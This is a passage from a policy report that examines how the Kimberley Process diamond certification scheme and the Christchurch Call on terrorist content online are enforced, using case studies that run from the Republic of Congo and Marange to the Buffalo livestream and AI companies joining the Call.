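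Monitoring visits are still fairly rare. The monitoring group finished six visit reports in 2026, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), while governments submitted 54 annual reports on themselves for 2025. The draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Los diamantes como factor que contribuye a los conflictos* (2025) calls such annual reports the main regular source of information on how participants apply the scheme. It also notes that contributions to the scheme's small secretariat in Botswana are voluntary.

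The founding text has no article on suspension or expulsion. If a participant has a concern about another, it tells the chair, who informs the rest and starts a dialogue. Participants still began removing countries within 15 months of the scheme's launch.

### The Republic of Congo's missing mines

The Republic of Congo, which lies across the river from the much larger, diamond-rich Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 because it had passed the required regulations. Global Witness complained in *Kimberley Process gets some teeth* that the entry test checked whether a country had rules on paper, but not whether officials enforced them.

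A review team led by South Africa visited the country from 31 May to 4 June 2004. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put the country's production at about 50,000 carats a year. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reported the team's confidential findings, which put exports at 5.2 million carats a year. That is 104 times the production figure, close to the team's own estimate of about 100 times. Even if the country had exported every carat it mined, about 5.15 million carats a year must have come from elsewhere, yet it had reported no imports.

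The declared prices were just as implausible. Officials had declared the stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 US cents a carat, when the average market price for rough diamonds was $75.90. A year's exports would be worth $5.1 million at the declared price and $395 million at the market average. The second figure is probably too high, because the DRC, the likely source, mines a lot of cheap industrial stones. But lower quality could hardly explain the whole gap, and the investigators suspected that officials were evading taxes and hiding revenue.

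Canada, which chaired the scheme that year, announced the country's removal on 9 July 2004. The Congolese mining ministry denied the findings and called the decision arbitrary. The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* pointed out that the removal owed much to Canada and that later chairs might be less aggressive.

Removal shut the Republic of Congo out of the main markets, but it could still legally trade with other non-participants, including Lebanon. A year later, Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs records of rough diamond imports from the Republic of Congo worth $156 million, about 30 times what a year of Congolese exports would have been worth at the Swiss price. According to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*, the participants readmitted the country at a meeting in Brussels in November 2007, after it had convinced visiting experts that its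 controls were tighter.

This remains the scheme's clearest success, but it was an easy case. If smugglers had added 20,000 carats a year to the country's production instead of five million, the excess might have gone unnoticed in the statistics.

### Three longer cases

All four countries in the table are participants again, according to the Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026).

| Country | Problem | Measure | End of the measure |
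| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republic of Congo | Exports about 100 times production | Removal, July 2004 | November 2007 |
| Venezuela | Mining without official exports | Withdrawal from trade, 2008 | 2016 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Rebels held the diamond fields | UN embargo, December 2005 | April 2014 |
| Central African Republic | Rebels overthrew the government and profited from mines | Embargo, mid-2013; partly eased in 2016 | November 2024 |

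Venezuela, by contrast, under-reported its exports. From 2005 the government recorded none, although miners kept digging, so the stones were leaving without certificates. In 2006 campaigners traced them to Guyana and Brazil, where dealers could pass them off as local. Under pressure from other participants, Venezuela agreed in 2008 to stop trading in rough diamonds. This changed little, because it had officially exported nothing for three years. The smuggled stones did not count as conflict diamonds because no rebel army was involved.

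In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels who took the north in 2002 controlled the main diamond fields. The Security Council imposed an embargo on Ivorian diamonds, but mining continued. The law journal article *The Kimberley Process* describes smuggling routes through Guinea and Mali. Guinea was a participant in the scheme, so if a dealer there passed off an Ivorian stone as Guinean, it could be exported with a genuine certificate.

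The Central African Republic was under the longest embargo. From 2016 it could export from zones that met four conditions, including government control and no rebel interference, and by 2019 eight districts in the south-west had qualified. The rest of the country could not export legally for 11 years. A UN panel estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, since the embargo began. *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, by IPIS, a Belgian research group in the scheme's civil society coalition, concludes that the embargo stopped neither smuggling nor conflict finance. Diggers got lower prices, and many switched to gold, which was not under sanctions and increasingly funded armed groups.

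When the participants lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic in Dubai in November 2024, most of those present stood and cheered, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. Armed groups were still fighting the government in many rural areas. The General Assembly draft says the lifting is subject to closer vigilance in 2025, but IPIS found few conditions beyond progress reports at two meetings. IPIS also notes that the UAE, which chaired the scheme that year and pressed for the change, had been the destination of most of the country's formal exports. That doesn't prove the decision was wrong, but a chair with an interest in the result is a risk when the scheme relies on its chair to act against a country.

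### Whether the scheme reduced conflict finance

Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002 and Angola's that April, before the first Kimberley certificate was issued, so sales of conflict diamonds would have fallen after 2003 even without the scheme. The common claim that they now make up less than 1 per cent of the trade is therefore weak evidence of what certification achieved. The figure also relies on a definition that covers only stones that finance rebels, and the civil society coalition disputes it, SABC News reported.

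Sierra Leone's legal diamond exports are better evidence, but they also suggest that peace was the main cause. They rose from about $1 million in 1999 to about $42 million in 2002, before the scheme began, and to more than $120 million in 2004. A national certificate that the Security Council had demanded in 2000 helped with the early rise. Kimberley probably contributed to the later rise, because exporters needed official papers to reach the big markets. But diggers were also returning to fields where armies had recently been fighting.

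Diplomatic endorsements are weaker evidence. The UN General Assembly adopted its latest resolution, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2026), without a vote in April. The previous year's draft credits the scheme with reducing the role of diamonds in war but gives no figures, and the governments that sponsored it take part in the scheme.

The Kimberley Process has a poor record in wars that continued or broke out after 2003, which are a fairer test of it. In Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, stones from rebel areas kept reaching buyers through neighbouring countries. The lower prices in the Central African Republic may plausibly have left armed groups less to tax, but the shift to gold would have offset some of that loss, and no one has measured either effect. The evidence supports the limited claim that certificates make it harder to sell smuggled diamonds in bulk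 through official channels and give governments a reason to record and tax exports, but there is little sign that they have cut off an armed group's income.

### The five questions for governments and companies

| Question | Participating government | Diamond company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the duty specific? | Yes on certificates, containers and statistics; much less so on controls at the mine | Yes at the border, where national law applies |
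| Does someone check it? | Peer teams, with the government's consent | Customs officers; auditors for the warranties |
| Can a body find a breach? | The participants together, by consensus | National authorities and courts, not the Kimberley Process |
| Does a cost follow? | Loss of nearly all legal trade | Penalties that vary by country |
| Can outsiders read the record? | Statistics, yes; review reports were confidential under the founding text | Only where national authorities publish cases |

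An embargo penalizes a country far more heavily than ICoCA can penalize a security firm, but it also hurts exporters who followed the rules. ICoCA can expel a single company, whereas the Kimberley participants can only shut down the exports of a country or district, and IPIS calls embargoes the one tool they have. Honest exporters in the Central African Republic lost their legal market along with the smugglers, who could still carry stones across a border and sell them there as local.

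## What counts as a conflict diamond and who can block a change

Kimberley participants can act against a country if its controls fall short of the scheme's standards, as the Republic of Congo's did, or if its exports include conflict diamonds. The scheme defines conflict diamonds so narrowly that a government whose police shoot diggers may avoid action on either ground if it keeps accurate records.

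The Kimberley Process founding text defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds "used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict aimed at ...". It also ties the definition to resolutions of the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

| Words in the definition | What they leave out |
| --- | --- |
| "rough diamonds" | Polished stones, even if their sale pays for a war |
| "rebel movements or their allies" | Soldiers, police, mine guards and criminal gangs with no link to rebels |
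| "to finance conflict" | Killings, torture and forced labour at a mine whose profits do not pay for fighting |
| "aimed at undermining legitimate governments" | Rebel groups fighting each other, or a government attacking its own people |
| "as described in relevant" Security Council resolutions | Arguably, any war on which the Council has passed no such resolution |

The General Assembly's December 2000 definition is slightly wider. As IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) shows, it covers rough diamonds that pay for rebels' "military activities" and mentions attempts to overthrow a government only as an example. Diamonds that fund a fight between two rebel groups over a mine would meet the UN definition but not, on its face, the Kimberley one. Kimberley's founding text also refers to the UN resolution, so a lawyer could argue for either reading.

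The reference to the Security Council may matter more, because the Council's five permanent members, including Russia, can veto resolutions. If the reference is a condition rather than a description, diamonds meet the definition only when a resolution covers them, and a permanent member can use its veto to exclude diamonds from any war it chooses.

### Marange: killings by state forces

Villagers found diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, in June 2006, and the ruling party, ZANU-PF, at first let anyone dig. Police took over that November, and in late October 2008 the army moved in against the illegal miners. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people in February 2009 and reported that soldiers had killed more than 200 people. Between 1 and 12 November 2008, the hospital morgue in Mutare, the nearest city, received 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds. Soldiers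 then forced adults and children to mine diamonds for them.

Zimbabwe's deputy mining minister told a Kimberley Process meeting in Namibia that security forces had killed nobody, the Mail & Guardian reported. The claim is hard to reconcile with the morgue's figures.

The Marange stones were rough diamonds but met no other part of the definition. The killers were soldiers, Zimbabwe was not at war, and the money enriched officers and politicians. Human Rights Watch accepted that the abuses had not occurred in armed conflict, but argued that participants should still class the stones as conflict diamonds because the abuses were as serious as those that had led to the scheme.

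Smuggling gave the participants another reason to act. A Kimberley review mission found widespread smuggling and abuses by the armed forces, and recommended suspending Zimbabwe. The participants instead agreed on a "joint work plan" in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*. Zimbabwe promised to withdraw its soldiers in phases but set no timetable. It could not legally export Marange diamonds until a monitor had examined and certified them. Human Rights Watch (2011) says the halt in exports began in June 2009, five months before the plan.

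The monitor, Abbey Chikane, reported in June 2010 that Zimbabwe had met the basic requirements. Human Rights Watch disagreed because it had found that soldiers still controlled most of the fields. A senior mining official told its researchers that smugglers might be taking as much as 60 per cent of the stones. In May, Farai Maguwu, a local researcher and member of the scheme's civil society coalition, had briefed Chikane on the abuses. Police raided Maguwu's office two days later, and by mid-June he was in custody.

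On 23 June 2011 the Kimberley chair, Mathieu Yamba, announced that two Marange mines could resume exports. JCK reported that most participants agreed but that the United States, Canada and the European Union had objected. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Perspectives #03/2011* (2011) reports that campaigners walked out of that month's meeting in protest and later announced a boycott of the November plenary.

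At the plenary in Kinshasa, participants approved exports by two companies, Marange Resources and Mbada, with immediate effect, Diamond World reported. The industry welcomed the deal. Global Witness, which left the scheme soon afterwards, objected that the deal separated exports from the reforms Zimbabwe had promised. The Kimberley Process' *Zimbabwe Annual Report 2011* records that a third company, Anjin, passed its check on 17 November.

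Zimbabwe could win approval by improving security and paperwork at particular mines, because the rules covered those things. They did not require it to prosecute anyone for the killings.

### Russia: a participant at war

Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds, and its sales help pay for its war against Ukraine, according to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service. The war comes much closer to the definition than Marange did, because diamond money is financing an armed conflict against a legitimate government. But the army belongs to a state, so Russian stones still qualify for Kimberley certificates.

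The G7 countries and the EU therefore acted outside the scheme. By January 2024 they had banned direct imports of Russian gem diamonds, and that March they began extending the ban to Russian stones cut in other countries. Russian rough diamonds can now reach Antwerp with a valid Kimberley certificate and still be illegal to import. The bans bind importers through national law and depend on where a stone was mined, which a certificate for stones of mixed origin may not show.

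Russia regards this as an attack on the scheme. Africanews' *UN assembly adopts resolution supporting ongoing efforts to eliminate blood diamonds trade* (2024) reported that Russia's representative at the UN accused Western countries in April 2024 of sabotaging cooperation on diamonds for geopolitical ends. African producers have also accused Western governments of using sanctions to bypass the Kimberley Process.

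### Whether a narrow scope is worth keeping

The best argument for a narrow definition also concerns Russia. If the participants expelled Russia, the ban on trading with outsiders would require them to give up about a third of the world's diamond output. Countries that cut or trade Russian diamonds might leave the scheme instead, and it would lose their customs checks and statistics.

A narrow scope also lets hostile governments cooperate. Lederer reports in *Russia and West join forces to tackle trade in ‘blood diamonds’* that Russia and the Western states quarrelled at that UN meeting in 2024, yet all joined the consensus on a resolution supporting the scheme. African producers also argue that judging the conduct of armies and police would politicise the scheme and infringe their sovereignty.

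The argument from membership is much weaker for Marange, because suspending Zimbabwe would not have taken a third of the world's diamonds off the certified market.

Critics say the narrow definition makes the certificate misleading. After the 2019 plenary, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition said certificates gave no guarantee against stones "tainted with blood". IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance challenges* argues that the scheme "does more to conceal problems" than to resolve them.

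Even supporters of the scheme admit that the definition has aged. Ellah Muchemwa, who directs the African Diamond Producers Association (ADPA), told JCK that there are fewer rebel movements than 20 years ago, and also called the scheme important to consumer confidence (*Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"*, 2025). Sellers could avoid misleading buyers by describing the certificate only as a check on rebel finance, but that would probably reassure fewer of them.

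### How one participant can stop a change

Under the founding text, participants make decisions by consensus, including decisions to amend the text itself. If they can't reach consensus, the chair holds consultations. If those fail, the existing rule stays in force, because there is no provision for a majority vote. There are 60 participants, counting the EU and its 27 members as one, and any one of them can block a change that the other 59 support.

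Observers from industry and civil society can speak, propose wording and lead negotiations, but they cannot approve or block a decision. A World Diamond Council representative, for example, led the negotiations on the definition. Civil society observers therefore have less power than the civil society members of ICoCA's board.

The consensus requirement protects whatever rule is already in place. For Marange, the work plan had made an export ban the default, so three objectors could dispute the chair's attempt to lift it. For the definition of a conflict diamond, the default is the 2002 text, so the consensus requirement protects governments that want to keep it.

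Participants have used their vetoes on much smaller matters. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Russia refused to support a plenary communiqué that acknowledged a request from Ukraine. Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme in 2026, and South Africa objected when the United Arab Emirates offered to stay on for another year. Participants finally chose India on 5 December 2025, less than four weeks before its term began, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Finally Secures 2026 Chair* (2025).

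### Reform attempts before 2025

In 2012 the Kimberley Process's American chair, Gillian Milovanovic, proposed widening the definition of a conflict diamond to cover diamonds linked to armed conflict or other violence in mining areas, whoever was responsible. She wanted to keep the scheme focused on rough stones, and said "We cannot be everything to everyone", according to *Kimberley Process executive calls to redefine concept of conflict diamond*. The participants did not adopt the proposal.

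At the Brussels plenary in 2018, Canada, the industry and civil society jointly proposed a definition that included systematic violence and forced labour. IPIS (2018) reported that delegates spent hours on whether to discuss these issues at all, and that several participants deliberately blocked debate on the substance. The review cycle ended in New Delhi in 2019 without a new definition.

The World Diamond Council also released its own text, which Rapaport published. It included "public security forces" among the groups whose violence could make a stone a conflict diamond, so it could have covered Marange. By 2025 the council's president, Feriel Zerouki, was arguing for the UN term "non-state armed groups" instead. The industry had moved towards the producers' position, perhaps because it saw no chance of agreement on anything broader.

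Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question more urgent and made agreement harder. That year the council's president told delegates in Botswana that failure was "not an option", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The 2023 plenary in Zimbabwe ended in deadlock too, according to *Kimberley Process Plenary Ends in Deadlock* (Jeffay, 2023).

### The African proposal and the Dubai plenary

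In May 2025 ADPA proposed replacing the reference to rebel movements with one to armed groups and to people or organisations under Security Council sanctions. Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Makes Headway in Expanding ‘Conflict Diamond’ Definition* reported that most participants were comfortable with this. Jeffay's *Conflict Diamonds* (2025) quotes fuller wording from November, which lists "armed groups, non-state armed groups" and sanctioned parties, along with their allies. That wording also covers purposes beyond war, described as "other operations", including attempts to undermine the "well-being of diamond communities".

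The proposal would have substantially widened the definition of a conflict diamond. *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025) reports that, according to the World Diamond Council, it covered militias, mercenaries, organised criminals and private military and security companies. It could have covered a force like the Wagner Group, which the security companies' code does not. But it would not have covered soldiers at Marange or the Russian army, and Russia could veto any Security Council sanctions on its own diamond companies.

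The participants met in Dubai from 17 to 21 November 2025, with ministers present for the first time since 2002. After eight years of lobbying by campaigners, they came close to agreeing that the definition should cover "systematic or widespread violence", but could not agree on whether violence by "state actors" should count. Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom refused to support a text that excluded such violence.

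Each side then blamed the other:

- ADPA named those six participants, and added the Civil Society Coalition, whose refusal had no formal effect.
- The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the UAE, blamed a "very small minority". Bin Sulayem (2025), in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, counted four opponents at the ministerial session and accused countries that had profited from "blood diamonds" of obstructing Africa.
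- The World Diamond Council blamed a few participants, without naming them, for putting politics before people.
- The EU insisted that the definition must cover states, and complained that others had prevented any discussion of Russian diamonds.
- The coalition wrote in the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that "Vetoes came from all sides". Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, told IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) that African countries, Russia and their allies opposed including state forces.

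The six blocked the proposal, but the text they wanted would have failed too, so the coalition's account explains the deadlock better. Bin Sulayem counted 30 supporters, including every African participant at the ministerial session. That is a large majority of those who took a side, but only half of the scheme's current membership. The United States did not attend, and Japan expressed no opinion.

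Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS and a member of the coalition, told JCK that the attempt was a "lost cause" from the outset, because the EU would never accept a new definition that still treated Russian diamonds as conflict-free. Zerouki thought the participants had come "extremely close". They may have been close on most of the wording, but the remaining dispute was over whether the scheme could judge its own members.

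Adding state actors to the definition would not have settled that either because, as the coalition pointed out, participants would veto any finding that particular stones were conflict diamonds. Russia could have accepted the new wording and then blocked its use against Russian stones. Still, a government that refused those stones could have cited the scheme's own definition.

### The New Delhi plenary of 2026

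The participants met again in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, and the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, called for an immediate decision instead of another review cycle. The meeting closed on 4 December without agreement on a new definition. According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, VanderLinden did not say who had prevented agreement. The coalition reported that participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds and the war in Ukraine.

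They did adopt four administrative decisions, IANS reported. These set out how to fund the secretariat from 2027 to 2029, approved its 2027 budget, provided for continuity of leadership when there is no vice-chair, and chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. The leadership provision was useful after the struggle to find a chair for 2026, but none of the decisions changed which diamonds the scheme excludes.

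Ghana chairs the scheme in 2027, and VanderLinden wants Ghana to take up the definition of a conflict diamond. After Dubai, Zerouki had expected the question to wait for the next review cycle, which starts in 2028. The founding text allows an earlier attempt, since any participant can propose an amendment in writing at least 90 days before a plenary.

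## The Christchurch Call on terrorist content online

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and about 4,000 saw the video before Facebook took it down. By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a statement by one of Facebook's lawyers, reports that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Its software blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000, or one in five, appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

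*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives Facebook's explanation of why its systems missed the broadcast. The detection software needed thousands of examples to learn from, and videos like this one were rare. Nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The report went into an ordinary queue because Facebook sped up reviews of recently ended broadcasts only when users reported a suicide. People then edited the video, filmed it off their screens or cut it into clips, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It matched some of them by their soundtrack because the picture had changed too much.

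### Who signed, and why the United States waited

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a summit in Paris on 15 May 2019, where 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Christchurch Call (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*). The companies included Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Amazon (Hemmadi, 2019, *Canada signs pledge to tackle violent and extremist content online*). DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* called it the first major multilateral statement signed jointly by governments and Silicon Valley giants. That overstates its novelty, since the Paris Call on cyberspace had been open to both since 2018.

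The Trump administration supported the Call's goals but did not sign. Newsweek reported that the administration cited freedom of expression and argued that the best tool against terrorist speech is "productive speech". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a good deal of extremist speech that signatories can ban, and Macron suggested this was why the United States could not sign.

The Biden administration joined the Call in May 2021. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) added that the United States would take no steps that violated the First Amendment or reasonable expectations of privacy. The other signatories gave up little by accepting this reservation, because the Call is voluntary and already requires respect for free expression. The change of president probably explains the decision to join better than any change in the legal problem.

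### Twenty-five promises

The Christchurch Call contains five commitments by governments, seven by companies and 13 by both together. Only a few are specific enough for an outsider to show that someone has broken them.

| Who promises | Commitment | Could an outsider show a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Enforce existing laws against producing or spreading terrorist content | Only where a government plainly ignores its own law |
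| Governments | "Consider appropriate action", such as industry standards or regulation | Hardly ever |
| Companies | Publish the consequences of sharing such content | Yes |
| Companies | Let users appeal when a company removes or blocks their content | Yes, if no appeal exists |
| Companies | Report regularly on how much content they detect and remove | Yes, if a company publishes nothing, though the text sets no interval |
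| Companies | Take "immediate, effective measures" on livestreaming | Only if a company does nothing |
| Companies | Review algorithms that may steer users towards such content | Rarely, because a review can stay internal |
| Both | Develop a way to respond quickly together after an attack | Yes |
| Both | Support smaller platforms with tools and databases | Only if nobody offers any help |

In the Call's best-known promise, companies commit to take measures "seeking to prevent" the upload and spread of terrorist content, including its immediate and permanent removal. This is weaker than the account in *Facebook, Twitter, and Alphabet Join Global Pledge to Combat Online Hate Speech* (Fouquet and Viscusi, 2019), which reported that the Call wanted such material "immediately and permanently" taken down. Under the Call's wording, a company whose filter misses a copy can say that it took measures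 and they failed.

The Call also does not define terrorist or violent extremist content. Some platforms ban only groups that a government or international body has listed, while others ban a much wider range of groups and speech. The same video could break one signatory's rules but not another's, and both companies could claim to comply with the Call.

### From an attack to a shared fingerprint

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, predates the attack, and the Call asked companies to invest in and expand it. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a number that software computes from an image or video. A company that finds a terrorist video adds its hash to the database, and other members compare that hash with those of files on their own services. This lets them recognise copies without exchanging the video or any information about who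 posted it.

Within a year or so of the summit there were also three crisis protocols, none of which had existed in March 2019. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* lists among them the Call's own protocol, which connects governments and companies, and GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol. It cites these as signs of the Call's first-year progress, along with the support of more than 50 countries and international organisations and ten companies. Those figures measure what the supporters had built and how many had joined, but don't show which of them were keeping their promises.

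GIFCT's protocol was the one that companies used to share hashes. Under the version in force in 2022, an incident had to meet four criteria:

- A terrorist or mass violence event was under way.
- The perpetrator or an accomplice had streamed or recorded video of it.
- The video showed murder or attempted murder.
- The video was on a member's platform, or so widely available that it would inevitably get there.

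After a formal decision to activate the protocol, GIFCT alerted its members, the government of the affected country and its own advisory committee. Members then added hashes of the video and related material. Each company judged matching files under its own terms of service and was not obliged to delete them. When attempts to upload new versions slowed, GIFCT closed the incident and held a debrief, but members could still add hashes.

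### Buffalo, 14 May 2022

Three years after Christchurch, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, which Amazon owns. This was the most thorough public test of these arrangements. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that he had considered Facebook but noted that its viewers need an account.

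Shooting began at about 2:30 pm. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots, whereas the Christchurch broadcast had run for 17 minutes. Ofcom put the audience at 28 or fewer, and Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022) put it at 22. Shared hashes could not have helped at this stage, because the video was still being made and nobody had a fingerprint of it. A researcher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that a viewer had probably flagged the stream to Twitch's moderators, though Twitch did not say how it found out.

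One viewer saved a copy. GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 pm, two hours and 22 minutes after the shooting began, according to the times in *Agnostic About Extremism* by ADL, an American group that monitors hate and extremism. GIFCT closed the incident at 6:31 pm the next day. In between, members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items, roughly 740 images and 130 videos, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022).

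A copy on the video site Streamable drew more than three million views, helped by links on much larger sites. Kotaku Australia reported that it was still viewable up to a day after the attack and circulated on Facebook for up to nine hours. GIFCT acknowledged in its debrief that the database could not yet hold hashes of web addresses, so a member could block the video itself and still miss a link to a copy on another company's site. The database also could not hold PDF files, which attackers often use for manifestos.

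Observers disagreed about whether platforms had contained the video of the Buffalo attack. Paul Ash, a New Zealand official who then ran the Call's secretariat, told RNZ (2022) that the video had not gone "viral", and partly credited GIFCT's protocol. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who advises the Counter Extremism Project, said in its *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that platforms had been "widely unsuccessful" in stopping re-uploads.

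Ash's word is hard to defend when one copy had three million views. He may still be right that fewer people came across the footage by accident than in 2019, but the published figures don't show whether he is. Facebook's 1.5 million is the number of copies that people uploaded or tried to upload to its services, while Streamable's three million is the number of views of a single copy. GIFCT members shared more than 800 distinct videos after Christchurch and about 130 after Buffalo. The drop might mean that fewer people were editing the footage, but it might also reflect a shorter video or a different way of grouping near-identical files. GIFCT warns that its count does not show how far the content spread.

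Ofcom met the platforms it regulated and held more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers, governments and other experts. It concluded that the Call, GIFCT and similar schemes had made a "notable impact" on the spread of such footage since Christchurch, but could not solve the problem alone, especially where membership was limited. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because Ofcom did not use its formal powers to establish the facts.

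The strongest evidence against the Call's success comes from the Buffalo gunman, who wrote that he first saw the Christchurch video on the message board 4chan. He copied large parts of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto and, like him, mounted a camera on his helmet. The Call's signatories had promised to work towards eliminating such content, but he could still find it, and it helped inspire him.

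GIFCT had activated the protocol only twice before Buffalo, after attacks in Halle, Germany, in 2019 and Glendale, Arizona, in 2020. It activated the protocol again after shootings in Memphis in September 2022 and Louisville in April 2023. After Memphis, GIFCT (2022) admitted that its public summary was late. It has since replaced the protocol with a "Perpetrator Content Incident", according to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 activations of its wider response framework in 2025, and 2026 set a record. The framework also covers incidents without a perpetrator's video, so comparing these totals with the handful of earlier activations does not prove that livestreamed attacks are becoming more common.

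### The five questions and the Streamable video

The video that circulated on Facebook for up to nine hours illustrates the five enforcement questions. Facebook had signed the Call, but the duty to take "measures" was too vague for nine hours of circulation to be a clear breach. Journalists and campaigners found the posts, since the Call has no inspectors. They could not have sought a ruling against Facebook under the Call, because it creates no panel or procedure for complaints. It also provides no penalty and no way to expel a signatory.

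GIFCT published the times and totals for the Buffalo attack but did not break them down by company, so readers cannot tell which members acted quickly. In the transparency reports that the Call requires, each company gives totals it has counted itself.

Ofcom, the British regulator, was the only official body that pressed a named platform to change. It opened no formal investigation into Twitch, TikTok or BitChute, the three platforms involved that it regulated at the time. But Ofcom (2023) announced that BitChute was improving its safety measures after the regulator raised concerns about them. Ofcom's authority came from British law and did not depend on whether a platform had signed the Call.

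This makes the Call weaker than the private security code for enforcement, though it has probably done more for coordination. Companies wanted the hashes and needed contacts at other platforms during an attack, so most had a reason to take part without the threat of a penalty. Sites that attract users by removing very little have the least reason to take part.

### Objections about free expression

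Critics worried from the start about who would decide what counts as extremist. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomed the demand for transparency but pointed out that governments define "terrorism" and "violent extremism" differently. A government could use a loose definition against its opponents. Nick Gillespie of the American magazine Reason objected to governments and corporations deciding together which speech is acceptable. Macron conceded at the summit that there were still "gray zones" to define.

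Under the Christchurch Call, every measure must respect human rights, including freedom of expression, and users must be able to appeal when a company removes a post or refuses an upload. The Call also calls on civil society groups to help users appeal. These safeguards are useful, but they come after the decision, and an automatic filter may block a video before anyone has considered why the user posted it.

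Rosen explains that in 2019 Facebook banned the Christchurch video even when people shared it to raise awareness or used a short segment in a news report. Such a broad ban is defensible for footage made to win followers for a killer. It would be harder to defend for a video of soldiers shooting civilians, which some viewers may see as propaganda and others as evidence of a war crime.

A shared database could also spread mistakes. If one member adds the hash of a lawful video, others may block it too, and a user who wins an appeal on one platform may have to appeal again on the next. GIFCT replies that its members decide for themselves how to handle each match. In 2025 it also offered them human rights training.

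Critics of GIFCT can still point out that its operating board consists of companies, while outside experts only advise. In November 2026, GIFCT said it was changing its advisory body to a "more flexible" model (GIFCT 2026). Civil society groups have more power in the private security association, where their directors can block a decision.

### A foundation, and the arrival of AI companies

The New Zealand prime minister's department ran the Call's secretariat for its first five years. In May 2024 New Zealand and France moved the work to a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, with Ash as its chief executive. The foundation helps signatories carry out the 25 commitments but has no authority over them. One of its projects is for smaller platforms, which often lack the staff to build their own filters. When the Christchurch Call announced a partnership with ROOST, a non-profit that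 Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord set up, it promised these platforms free, open-source tools for handling terrorist content.

In October, Ash (2026) wrote in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* that online safety forums had become strained, that some had struggled to keep people taking part, and that attention and money had moved to AI. He heads one such forum, which gives him an interest in saying this. GIFCT was still growing, however. It gained seven members in 2025, including TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic, and had 44 by November 2026.

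OpenAI and Anthropic have also joined the Call itself, but its text fits them awkwardly because it was written with users who upload files and watch streams in mind. A hash can identify a known video, but not a new conversation with a chatbot.

The Call commits companies and governments to cooperate in investigating illegal online activity connected with terrorist content that a company has detected or removed, but it does not specify when a company should warn the police about violence that a user may be planning. A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 exposed this gap. Windeler and Rice report in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the shooting, and that OpenAI did not contact local police despite recommendations from its safety team.

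Mackenzie Rice of the foundation has helped build a test called Elevate for a different risk, which is that a chatbot will encourage a user's grievances until violence seems justified. Researchers write messages that a vulnerable person might send, have a simulated user hold a long conversation with the chatbot, and score the chatbot's replies against criteria drawn up with governments, companies and civil society groups. Some conversations test whether the chatbot recognises a dangerous request for information, and others test whether it makes an angry user more extreme.

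The foundation has tested 11 chatbots. Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that judges often disagreed about how risky a conversation was, so a chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of the judges fail it. The foundation also worked with the research institute VPI on a report about AI and violent extremism, which VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) announced in November. The report's title calls for AI safety tests designed around specific threats.

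## The Paris Call and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord

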